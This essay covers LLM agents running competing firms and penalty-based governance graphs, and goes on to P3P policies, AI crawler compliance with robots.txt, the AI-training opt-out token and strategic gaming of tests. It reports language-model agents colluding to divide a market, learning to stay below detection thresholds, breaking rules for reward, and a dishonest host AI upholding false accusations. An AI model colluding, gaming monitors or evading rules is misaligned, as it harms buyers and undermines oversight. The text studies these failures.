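The benchmark tests check one agent's actions at a time, so they can miss a cartel, as the rules of the electronic fish market can. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a published file of rules and penalties would stop language models running two competing firms from dividing the market. Enforced penalties lowered the study's collusion score substantially, while a written ban barely changed it. But the score measures how the firms divide production, not what buyers pay, so the result is weaker evidence about cartels than it looks.

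### Two firms and two products

In a Cournot market, a model that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The experiment copies the market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which each product's price is:

price = 100 − (total output ÷ 2)

Firm 1 can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50. Firm 2's costs are the other way round. Neither can make more than 100 units per round.

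Suppose the firms compete, and call their outputs of product A q₁ and q₂. Firm 1's profit on A is (100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁, which is highest when q₁ = 60 − q₂/2. Similarly, firm 2's profit is highest when q₂ = 50 − q₁/2. Both equations hold only if firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. This is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its output while the other's stays the same. For product B, the firms' roles are reversed.

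The firms could instead divide the market, with each making only its cheaper product. A firm that has a product to itself earns the most by making 60 units.

| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm, per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

Each firm then has an incentive to cheat. If firm 2 also made 20 units of A, the price of A would fall to $60. Firm 2 would gain $200 and firm 1 would lose $600. Firms that meet every round may not cheat because they expect retaliation.

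The models couldn't communicate with each other. They received up to 30 rounds of past outputs, prices and profits, along with their own earlier notes, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

### From a warning to a suspension

The software publishes the rules in a manifest before the first round. The main part of the manifest is a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them.

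| State | Consequence | Way back to "active" |
|---|---|---|
| Active | none | |
| Warning | a public notice | expires after a set time |
| Fined | loses 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | sustained recovery, or spending a credit |
| Credited | a short rehabilitation period | expires after a set time |
| Suspended | produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | expires after a set time |

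Suppose the two firms divide the market. A detector called the Oracle, which is ordinary code with no language model, measures how far one firm dominates each product and how far each firm specialises. It also looks for firms that change their output together or keep it unusually similar. If the division persists, the Oracle opens a case under the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently. A program in the manifest then requests a move, using a label such as:

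```
P2_independent_decision:active->warning
```

Another component, the Controller, issues the warning only after checking that the manifest declares this move, that the firm is in the right starting state and that any waiting period is over. If the program requested the immediate suspension of an active firm, the Controller would reject the request because the graph has no such move.

If the division continues, the Controller fines the firm. After two consecutive rounds of recovery, the firm receives a credit that lowers the fine by one level, but it gets no relief while its product remains too concentrated. The Controller records every move, including those it blocks, in a log that allows additions but no changes. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the manifest, a code that would change if anyone altered the rules, so an auditor can check which rules applied.

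The fines have to outweigh the gains from collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues express this as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market is worth an extra $356 per round. A 35% fine on $1,800 costs $630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. With a 100% fine, that threshold falls to 20%.

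Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, present the fines as the "or else" that turns a norm into a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. They also describe simpler graphs. One with only the states "active" and "suspended" needs about three settings, but it treats a minor anomaly like a blatant cartel. A four-state ladder allows proportionate responses, but someone has to choose at least 18 settings.

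### A written ban compared with fines

The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no competition rules. In the second, the prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring the firms' decisions. The third used the governance graph. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. These six pairings produced 90 runs per regime.

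Each run received a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, which is 0.5 if they split a product equally and 1 if one firm makes all of it. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the firm's average output. A run is "severe" if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above its Cournot–Nash level.

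| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Under the graph, the average tier was 1.28 standard deviations lower than without rules (Cohen's d, a measure of effect size) and 1.21 lower than with the written ban. Both are large effects, and the average fell in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects. It lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini's average rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

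The threat of fines alone was rarely enough, and the Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and turned down 244 requests for suspension because the firms hadn't coordinated for enough rounds in a row.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under the graph also received a notice each round. It contained their own status, their rival's status, and advice to diversify across products. No group received these notices without the fines.

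### Market shares and prices

The rule requires firms to choose their quantities independently, but the Oracle can't observe how they choose. The Oracle and the score both rely mainly on market shares. Applying the researchers' formulas to the example above shows what market shares miss. Each row gives the two firms' outputs of product A, which are reversed for product B.

| Output of A (firm 1, firm 2) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
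|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (market division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 38 and 22 | $70.00 | $1,580 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues often saw firms settle at about 80 and 5 units of output. This scores as severe collusion, although buyers pay less than they would under competition. If the firms instead made 38 and 22 units, they would charge the full cartel price but score 0, because their shares would be close to the competitive ones. The Oracle might detect a sharp cut in output by both firms in the same round, but they could make the cut in small steps. Agents do sometimes collude by restricting output. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), paired language models produced less and raised the market price.

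The reported profits raise further doubt about whether the ungoverned firms were overcharging. Together they earned an average of $79,829 per run, about what competing firms would earn in 28 rounds. Lin and colleagues' runs lasted 50 rounds. If these runs did too, the ungoverned firms earned little more than half of what competing firms would have. The reported "profit excess" of 26.63 seems to come from dividing a whole run's profit by a single round's competitive profit.

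The same researchers also designed the detector, the penalties and the score. The detector and the score share their two main measures, so a firm that diversifies to escape a fine automatically improves its score. The team chose the fines and other settings in pilot runs, then fixed them before the main experiment. This guards against tuning the rules to the final results, but not against a flawed measure. The score also cannot distinguish firms that stopped colluding from firms that learned to stay just below the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concede that firms may game fixed thresholds and that a two-firm market is narrow. They recommend tests with three or more firms and with communication between them.

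Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that even a high price doesn't prove collusion. A cartel holds together because its members punish cheating, so Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one firm to cheat in the copy, and check whether its rival retaliates. Of nine untrained models they tested in a price-setting game, only one punished cheaters. In the Cournot market, the equivalent test would be to make firm 2 produce some of product A and see how firm 1 responds. Without this test, a firm that specialises because one product is cheaper to make can look like a cartel member.

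### Bans and penalties in other experiments

Later experiments have tested bans and penalties in other settings, though not the same graph in the same market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) scored prices on an index where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. With a prompt that encouraged high prices, two firms run by DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.57. A warning about monitoring lowered the score to 0.24, and a financial penalty lowered it to 0.08. The firms saw their profits fall but didn't know about the penalty, so a financial penalty can work without a notice explaining it. Garra ran only seven trials per condition, all with one model.

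Real markets may also be harder to rig than a market with two similar firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding firms broke up collusion between language models. When the firms differed in how patiently they waited for profits, their prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%.

A written rule can work well when agents give up little by obeying it. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), agents decided whether to send a restricted file to an outside specialist. Agents given a detailed written rule did not break it in any of 384 episodes. A coded check let through 22 violations because it relied on a permission label that agents could change by converting the file. A check that used the original permission let none through. The forbidden route earned 10 points and an approved one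 earned 9, so the agents had little to gain from breaking the rule. In the Cournot market, by contrast, dividing the market raises a firm's profit by 25%.

Penalties may also come too late to change behavior. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents had to reject each other's work unless they received a complete log, which was always too long to send. Most learned to accept the work anyway because acceptance usually earned a reward. Once they had learned this, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect on any of the three models. When a message explained the violation, GPT-6-Luna's violation rate fell from 83% to 19%, but the other two models stayed above 80%. Letting the agents send complete logs solved the problem immediately. In the Cournot market, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, perhaps before the firms had settled into a habit.

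Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, found that some agents ignore punishment. In a simulated town of Grok agents, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. Blocking crimes before they happened worked in every run. The offender's prompt had encouraged its behaviour, and the researchers helped design the blocking system, so the difference between punishing and blocking may be smaller elsewhere. They also tested a dishonest central host, which let its own agents commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. The Cournot experiment assumes an honest Oracle and Controller. Its public log would expose false fines only if outsiders could compare the entries with the firms' actual output.

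### Rules for the agents in a building

Blocking an action beforehand requires a limit that software can check in advance. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes this for office buildings where different parties' agents share the heating and cooling. The parties can change ordinary rules by recording their consent. Changing an "entrenched" rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human approval. In simplified form, the temperature rules are:

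```
ordinary:    21 <= temperature <= 26
             tenant's agent may raise the upper limit to 27
entrenched:  temperature <= 28 in occupied rooms
```

In Ghoroghi's example, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay the building to use 120 kilowatts less on a summer afternoon. The tenant's agent accepts a limit of 27°C, and the building operator's agent proposes a plan. A verifier program simulates the plan with a thermal model that could be wrong by 1.2 degrees. It checks the predicted temperature against the ordinary limit, then adds 1.2 degrees to the prediction before checking it against the entrenched limit, which protects occupants who had no say in the deal.

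| Plan | Predicted peak | Peak plus 1.2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the cooling water 3 degrees warmer | 27.5°C | 28.7°C | refuse |
| Cool the building first, then make the water 2 degrees warmer | 26.7°C | 27.9°C | accept |

The refusal lists the limits that the plan would break, so the operator's agent can revise the plan. The whole exchange takes 47 seconds. The effects of the building's carbon limit are harder to predict, so auditors instead check that limit against meter readings afterwards.

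The accepted plan is only 0.1 degrees below the entrenched limit. Ghoroghi expects agents to exploit published error margins in this way, and suggests limiting how often they can resubmit a plan and penalising those whose rooms are regularly warmer than predicted. Wrongful refusals are harder to detect, because nobody can measure the temperature that a rejected plan would have produced.

Nobody has tested these rules in a building or a simulation, and the figures are illustrative. Ghoroghi notes that real thermal models often have larger errors. With a margin of two degrees, the verifier would reject the revised plan too. The example also covers only one request. Each accepted plan uses some of the building's spare cooling capacity, so agents might rush to claim it first. Ghoroghi leaves open how they should share it.

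## Measurements of machine-readable declarations on the web

Ghoroghi's verifier would stop a bad plan before it was carried out. Most machine-readable statements on the web are declarations, which nobody checks in advance, so researchers can only compare them afterwards with what websites and crawlers did. They have done this on a large scale for two formats, P3P and robots.txt. Websites used P3P, a standard from 2002, to describe their own privacy practices, and these descriptions were often false. Websites use robots.txt to state how they want crawlers to behave, and many crawlers disregard it.

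### Five tokens and a browser

The web standards body W3C designed the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) so that a browser could compare a website's privacy practices with the user's wishes, and nobody would have to read the policy. A site could publish a full policy as a structured file. It could also send a compact policy with each cookie, the small piece of data that a site stores in a browser to recognise it later. A compact policy is a string of three- and four-character codes called tokens, like this invented one from a telemarketing company:

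```
NON TEL OUR IND PHY
```

| Token | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NON | Can users see the data about them? | no |
| TEL | What is the data for? | telemarketing |
| OUR | Who receives it? | the company itself |
| IND | How long does the company keep it? | indefinitely |
| PHY | What kind of data is it? | details for reaching someone in the physical world, such as a phone number |

A site had to answer all five questions unless it declared that it collected nothing identifiable. Adding an "o" to a purpose, as in "TELo", meant that users could opt out.

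Versions 6 to 8 of Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these tokens to filter cookies. A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site the user is visiting, often an advertiser. At the default setting, which most users never changed, the browser rejected such a cookie if the company sent no compact policy or declared in it that it collected personal data without offering a choice. It would therefore reject the telemarketer's cookie.

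If the company deletes "PHY", it is in effect claiming to collect no data of any kind, because a P3P policy lists what a site does and a missing token counts as a denial. That claim is absurd for a telemarketer, and the shorter policy breaks the standard, but Internet Explorer would now accept the cookie. The browser looked only for objectionable combinations of tokens. It ignored tokens it didn't recognise and never checked that a policy covered all five questions.

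This gave companies an incentive to send gibberish, because an advertiser that did so kept its cookie, while one that sent no policy lost it and one that sent an honest policy might lose it too. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) reports that in 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was "HONK", which is not a P3P token.

### Errors in a third of the policies

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues crawled 55,636 web addresses and collected compact policies from 33,139 sites. Most of the addresses came from the cache of a search engine for privacy policies. They added the 100 most-visited sites, the sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks.

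Comparing so many policies with what the sites actually did was impossible, so the researchers wrote a program to find mistakes that show in the policy itself. It looked for tokens that don't exist, questions without an answer, and contradictions, such as telemarketing by a company that claims to have no phone numbers. One policy can contain several errors:

| Error | Sites | Share of all sites |
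|---|---|---|
| Any error | 11,176 | 33.7% |
| A required token is missing | 6,402 | 19.3% |
| A token doesn't exist | 3,839 | 11.6% |
| The site analyses individuals but lists no data that could identify them | 3,977 | 12.0% |

Internet Explorer would have blocked cookies for only 263 of the 11,176 faulty policies, leaving about 98% of them unaffected. It would also have blocked cookies for 118 of the 21,963 policies without a detectable error. Overall, the filter would have accepted about 99% of the policies, giving users almost no protection.

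The error rate is less reliable, because the addresses were not a random sample of the web. Six domains, most of them hosts of many small sites, accounted for about 40% of the faulty policies. Counting each domain only once lowered the rate from 34% to 24%. But the program could detect only errors that were evident from the policy alone. It would miss a contradiction like that of the streaming site Hulu, which declared that it linked no personal data to its cookies although its written privacy policy stated that it did.

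### Accidents and copied workarounds

Many of the errors look like accidents. Administrators swapped letters, writing "OPT" for "OTP", or used "CUS", a token that existed only in early drafts of the standard. Some declared that they collected nothing identifiable and then listed email addresses, perhaps without realising that an email address identifies somebody. Sites with this kind of contradiction seem to have been trying to comply, since about 35% of them had also published a full policy, compared with only 7% of sites with missing tokens.

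Thousands of other sites used identical strings, and Leon and colleagues traced the most common ones to their sources. One source was Microsoft's support website, which advised administrators to send "CAO PSA OUR" as a workaround when Internet Explorer mistook part of a site's own page for third-party content and blocked its cookies. That policy is invalid because it doesn't state what data the site collects or how long the site keeps it. The string appeared 2,756 times and made up 43% of the policies with missing tokens. Many of the people who copied it probably didn't mean to deceive anyone and were only repairing a broken page, but they still made a false statement about privacy.

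A longer string came from a blog post that promised it would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". It appeared 4,360 times, in 13% of the policies collected, and the program found nothing wrong with it. The researchers then looked for the written privacy policies of 30 sites that used it. Fifteen sites had none, and the other 15 had policies that did not match the string. If those sites are typical, the largest group of false declarations in the study passed every check.

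Of the 391 TRUSTe sites with compact policies, 134 had errors, about the same rate as in the whole sample, so certification made no visible difference. A warning may have been more effective than certification. One question-and-answer site told administrators that the tokens "have real world meanings" and that a false policy was a lie to their users. Its sample policy never appeared in the data, though the site may also have had fewer readers than Microsoft.

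### The case for regulators

Microsoft could have made the browser reject policies with missing or contradictory tokens. Leon and colleagues expected this to reduce such errors, because companies would lose cookies until they fixed their policies, but they thought less detectable errors might increase. The blog's string shows how easily a company could replace an invalid policy with a valid but untrue one to get its cookies accepted.

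Somebody therefore has to compare a site's declaration with its conduct and penalise any mismatch, and the researchers wanted regulators to do this. In 2002 regulators from several countries had agreed that a P3P policy is a representation that consumers can be expected to rely on. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and had already pursued companies over ordinary privacy policies. By 2010 it had not pursued any company over a machine-readable policy, although the researchers believed it had the authority.

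Their argument is strong for a site like Hulu, where a regulator could compare the two policies. It is harder to apply to "HONK", which contains no testable claim, so a regulator would have to argue that the deception lay in getting past the browser. W3C declared P3P obsolete in 2018.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

P3P failed mainly because the sites that wrote the declarations had a reason to misstate them. Robots.txt has the opposite weakness, because a website has little reason to misstate its wishes but a crawler may have a reason to ignore them. Here is a short file for an airline:

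```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /fares/
Allow: /fares/timetable

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each group begins with the name of a crawler, and the asterisk covers every crawler not named in another group. A price-comparison crawler should stay out of "/fares/paris" but may load "/fares/timetable", because the longer matching path takes priority. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, follows only its own group, so it must avoid the drafts but is not covered by the ban on fares. An airline that added the second group as an extra restriction would have mistakenly allowed GPTBot to crawl its fares.

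### Four files on one university site

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers change their behaviour when a site's robots.txt file changes. They used four versions of the file on a busy website at their university, each for two weeks. The original closed only three minor areas to crawlers. The second contained a request to wait 30 seconds between pages, a widely used instruction that isn't part of the official standard. The third allowed most crawlers into just one section, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. At the university's request, the researchers exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Bing's, from the restrictions in the last two files.

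For the delay, a crawler's score is the share of its pauses that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two files, it is the share of its requests that went to permitted addresses, which always include robots.txt itself. These are the scores for some of the types of crawler:

| Type | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawlers for search-engine optimisation (SEO) | 65% | 83% | 64% |
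| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engines | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All types, including others | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Headless browsers, which scrapers often use, are ordinary browsers that a program operates without a screen. Their low scores are unsurprising because the people who run them have usually chosen not to identify their crawlers.

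Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules become stricter. Crawlers complied much more with the delay than with the two bans, but part of that difference comes from crawlers that were already slow before the delay was introduced. They also counted a crawler that visited only once as having waited.

The difference between the two bans is much less certain, because the averages give more weight to crawlers that made more requests. Suppose one crawler obeys a total ban and makes ten requests, all for robots.txt, while another ignores the ban and loads 990 pages. Half of the crawlers complied, but the weighted average is 1%. If each of the nine crawler types in the study counts equally, average compliance is 38% under both bans and 67% under the delay.

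The 19% average for search crawlers when the site was closed may also understate their compliance. The five whose results appear individually scored between 36% and 100%, so others must have pulled the average down. If those others include the crawlers of Google and Bing, which the university had exempted, much of the apparent noncompliance was permitted.

Results for individual crawlers are more useful to a website owner. When the whole site was closed, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot requested only robots.txt. Under the third file, ClaudeBot kept to the permitted section, but only 31% of GPTBot's requests did. ByteDance's Bytespider had made no promise to obey, and 0% and 3% of its requests complied under the two bans. But a promise did not reliably predict compliance. BrightEdge, an SEO company, says it respects robots.txt, yet every request its crawler made to the closed site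 broke the rule.

### Borrowed names and unread files

Crawlers choose their own names, so a scraper that called itself Googlebot would have received Googlebot's exemption on the university's site. Kim and colleagues found that such spoofing could explain some of the violations attributed to otherwise obedient crawlers. A disobedient scraper that uses ClaudeBot's name lowers ClaudeBot's compliance score, while scrapers that use an exempt name or pose as ordinary visitors aren't counted. The scores therefore mainly describe crawlers that identify themselves as crawlers, whether or not they give their real names.

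Nine of the 34 crawlers in the delay test never opened the file, nor did 15 of the 47 in each of the tests with bans. Some of these still appeared to comply, possibly because they used a copy from elsewhere or happened to act within the rules. On three other sites the researchers observed, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once a week, while Google's guideline is once a day. Crawlers may therefore still visit a section a week after the site owner closes it, because they haven't read the updated file.

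A much lower figure came in November 2026 from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic to more than 50 publishers' sites. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to those sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This percentage doesn't measure whether the crawlers obeyed the file. A crawler that reads robots.txt once and then loads 10,000 permitted pages complies fully, but only 0.01% of its requests are for the file. Spread evenly over 50 sites, 0.15% of a billion requests in 30 days is about 1,000 checks per site per day.

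*Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) reports that robots.txt works for crawlers that gather training data or build search indexes, but most programs that fetch a page at a user's request ignore it. For example, if a user asks an assistant to look up a fare, the assistant may open a page that the airline has closed to crawlers. The assistant's maker can argue that this counts as a visit by the user. If the airline disagrees, it has to block the request at its server.

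### One line for every AI company

*Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to a Google video from October 2026, robots.txt covers crawling but not the use of the content afterwards, so even a crawler that obeys it learns only where it may go. A newspaper may want search engines to list its articles but not want AI companies to train models on them. It can approximate this by blocking GPTBot and allowing OpenAI's search crawler, but it needs a similar rule for every company and has to keep the list up to date.

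The IETF's AI Preferences working group has been working on this problem since early 2025. It works on declarations, which *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) distinguishes from active measures such as paywalls and blocking. The group has adopted one draft that defines the uses a site can accept or refuse, and another that specifies how to state these preferences in robots.txt.

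On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a separate proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It adds no instructions and no grammar to robots.txt. A site owner writes an ordinary group but, in place of a crawler's name, puts a "policy token" that stands for a use:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example from the draft disallows AI training on the whole site except the press kit. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards lines in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise, so a new instruction would have no effect on it. Existing software can parse a group with an unfamiliar name, and a crawler that doesn't recognise the token skips it.

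In this group, the existing "Disallow" rule has a new meaning, "don't train on these pages", and a crawler that respects it may still download them. A group for all crawlers, marked with an asterisk, never applies to the token. A newspaper whose file already disallows all pages for all crawlers therefore expresses no preference about training under this scheme until it adds the new group.

This change also makes compliance much harder to measure. Kim and colleagues could detect a crawler's visit to a forbidden page because the server logged it. With the token, the logs can be identical whether a company honours it or ignores it, because the difference arises later, when somebody assembles the training data.

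### What each company promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley told the working group's mailing list that Anthropic had begun to implement it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, compares the four commitments:

| Company | Start | Effect beyond training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | work has begun, no date | none announced |
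| Google | early 2027 | also keeps pages out of some Gemini answers |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | none, since AI answers have their own setting |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | none announced |

The same line will thus have different consequences at different companies. Google's existing Google-Extended control covers both the training of its Gemini models and "grounding", the use of web pages to support an answer as the model writes it. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an announcement that Google plans to treat the token as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for that control. Without such a rule, a newspaper that refuses training will also lose its place in grounded answers in the Gemini app. If it explicitly allows Google-Extended to get that place back, it permits training again. Neither choice affects ordinary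 Google search results.

Microsoft has separate controls for AI training and AI search grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a publisher that keeps its articles out of training but lets Microsoft's Copilot cite them. A third setting allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other companies.

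Since 2023, publishers have been able to restrict Microsoft's AI products with two older tags, NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE, which Microsoft described in *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*. These tags stop working as AI controls on 1 March 2027, but according to Sasson, Microsoft will disregard them across a whole site sooner if it detects either of the new preferences there. Because grounding is allowed by default, a newspaper that adds only the training token could open its older articles to AI answers while believing it had tightened its rules.

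In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises that its existing controls for individual crawlers will continue to apply. Sasson notes that OpenAI hasn't explained which rule takes precedence if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. Meta has not committed to the token, according to Abu-Fadel, though it says it supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

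### What the coverage left out

Alissa Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) objects that much of the coverage overlooked the token's lack of official status. The IETF receives more than 1,000 individual drafts every year, and the working group had not yet discussed this one. The group's own draft on robots.txt already contained a similar mechanism. The token's practical advantage is that many existing crawlers could read it sooner. Cooper expects that the token could become the standard in practice, whatever the group decides, if the four largest search and AI providers deploy it.

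Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, dislikes that prospect and told reporters that backing a draft before its review was "the antithesis" of the standards process. The companies' answer, that publishers had waited almost two years for a result, is reasonable. But a company that builds the mechanism first also gains influence over what it covers.

Cooper also points out that the token covers only AI training. The working group had nearly settled its definition of training and had provisionally agreed on one for search, but it was still arguing over a broader category that includes grounding and other uses of content while a model answers questions. Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, could have used the search definition to let sites declare "search: yes; AI training: no" but did not. Meanwhile, publishers and AI companies have become more concerned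 with models using content to answer questions, because a reader who gets the answer from a model may never visit the site.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, pointed out that the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A company could therefore honour the token on every page its own crawler visits and still train on a copy of the same article from another source. Bannister called the token "window dressing", but still thought publishers should use it alongside other controls.

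### When a declaration binds in law

Robots.txt is not a contract, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal in most situations. EU copyright law gives some machine-readable declarations more force. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has "expressly reserved" that use. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. If the reservation is valid, the exemption no longer applies, and a company needs a licence or another legal basis to copy the work for mining.

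Springer criticises the token for treating training as allowed until a publisher refuses, but the EU directive also allows mining unless the owner reserves that right. Even then, Article 3 lets research organisations mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them.

Courts have disagreed about what "machine-readable" means. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while compiling a dataset for AI training. The picture agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for research. It added that a reservation in ordinary language might well count as machine-readable, because AI systems can now understand such text. It reasoned that companies could hardly use the exemption to develop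 such systems and then claim that the systems couldn't interpret a reservation.

The appeal court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about the wording. It assessed the wording against the technology available when LAION made the copy, and Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could interpret the agency's terms and act on them. So the same sentence could fail as a reservation against a copy made in 2021 but succeed against a later one. A formal notation avoids that uncertainty, because parsers could read "Disallow: /" long before language models existed.

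Formal notation can fail by being too narrow. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court considered a claim by Dutch news publishers against HowardsHome, a media-monitoring service that collected their articles. The publishers' robots.txt files excluded several AI crawlers by name, and the court found that this did not validly reserve their rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler wasn't listed. A token that names a purpose would work better here than a list of crawlers, although a media monitor that trains no model could argue that a refusal of "AI training" doesn't apply to it.

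The EU's AI Act builds on the same reservation by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as the IETF standardised it, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable formats that standards bodies or rights holders have widely adopted. Cooper writes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed, and that work on the code helped to prompt the AI Preferences group. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

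Google presents the token as consistent with the code, since the code recognises robots.txt. It is less clear whether the code obliges a signatory to obey the token. Under the existing standard alone, a group headed "__usage_ai-training" applies to a crawler of that name, and no such crawler exists. The obligation would have to come from the commitment to other widely adopted formats, so it would strengthen as more websites used the token. A court applying the directive could accept the token more readily, because the directive doesn't require a particular format and the token's meaning is hard to mistake.

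The law also protects rights holders, who often do not control robots.txt. Kneschke, for example, could not edit the agency's file. If somebody copies a photograph to a site without restrictions, a crawler finds no reservation there, even if the photographer's own site has one. Metadata inside the image could carry the reservation to the copy, provided that nobody strips it out and the company that collects the image looks for it.

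## Studies of how firms, sellers and AI agents adapt to machine readers

Some of the companies that sent Internet Explorer meaningless P3P policies knew what the browser checked, and it accepted their cookies. Any published test gives people a reason to change whatever it measures. Researchers have observed this in listed companies whose reports are read by software, in AI agents that advertise to other agents, and in language models that look for gaps in rules. A test can also lead people to do better work or describe it more clearly.

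### A punctuality test for airlines

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, point out that if schools selected pupils on this basis, parents could buy "an attic full of unread books". They model the problem as a game with two moves. First, an institution publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects applicants by their features. An applicant with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that gives the highest value of:

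f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected therefore gains 2 by being accepted, and makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

The same reasoning applies to amounts in euros. Suppose a booking service for AI assistants lists only airlines with at least 80% of flights arriving on time, and a listing is worth €100,000 a year to an airline. An airline can raise its on-time rate by hiring spare crews, which costs €20,000 per percentage point. It can also pad its timetable, for instance by scheduling 80 minutes for a one-hour flight, which costs €10,000 per point because each plane makes fewer trips.

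| Honest score | Cost of reaching 80 by padding | Cost of reaching 80 with crews | Airline's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | €0 | €0 | change nothing and get listed |
| 77 | €30,000 | €60,000 | pad and get listed |
| 74 | €60,000 | €120,000 | pad and get listed |
| 70 | €100,000 | €200,000 | change nothing and stay unlisted |

Hiring crews and padding schedules both raise an airline's score, but hiring crews is a real improvement because passengers arrive sooner, while padding changes only the measurement. If the service measured delays against each route's usual flying time, padding would not raise the score. The airline on 77 would then hire crews, and the airline on 74 would give up.

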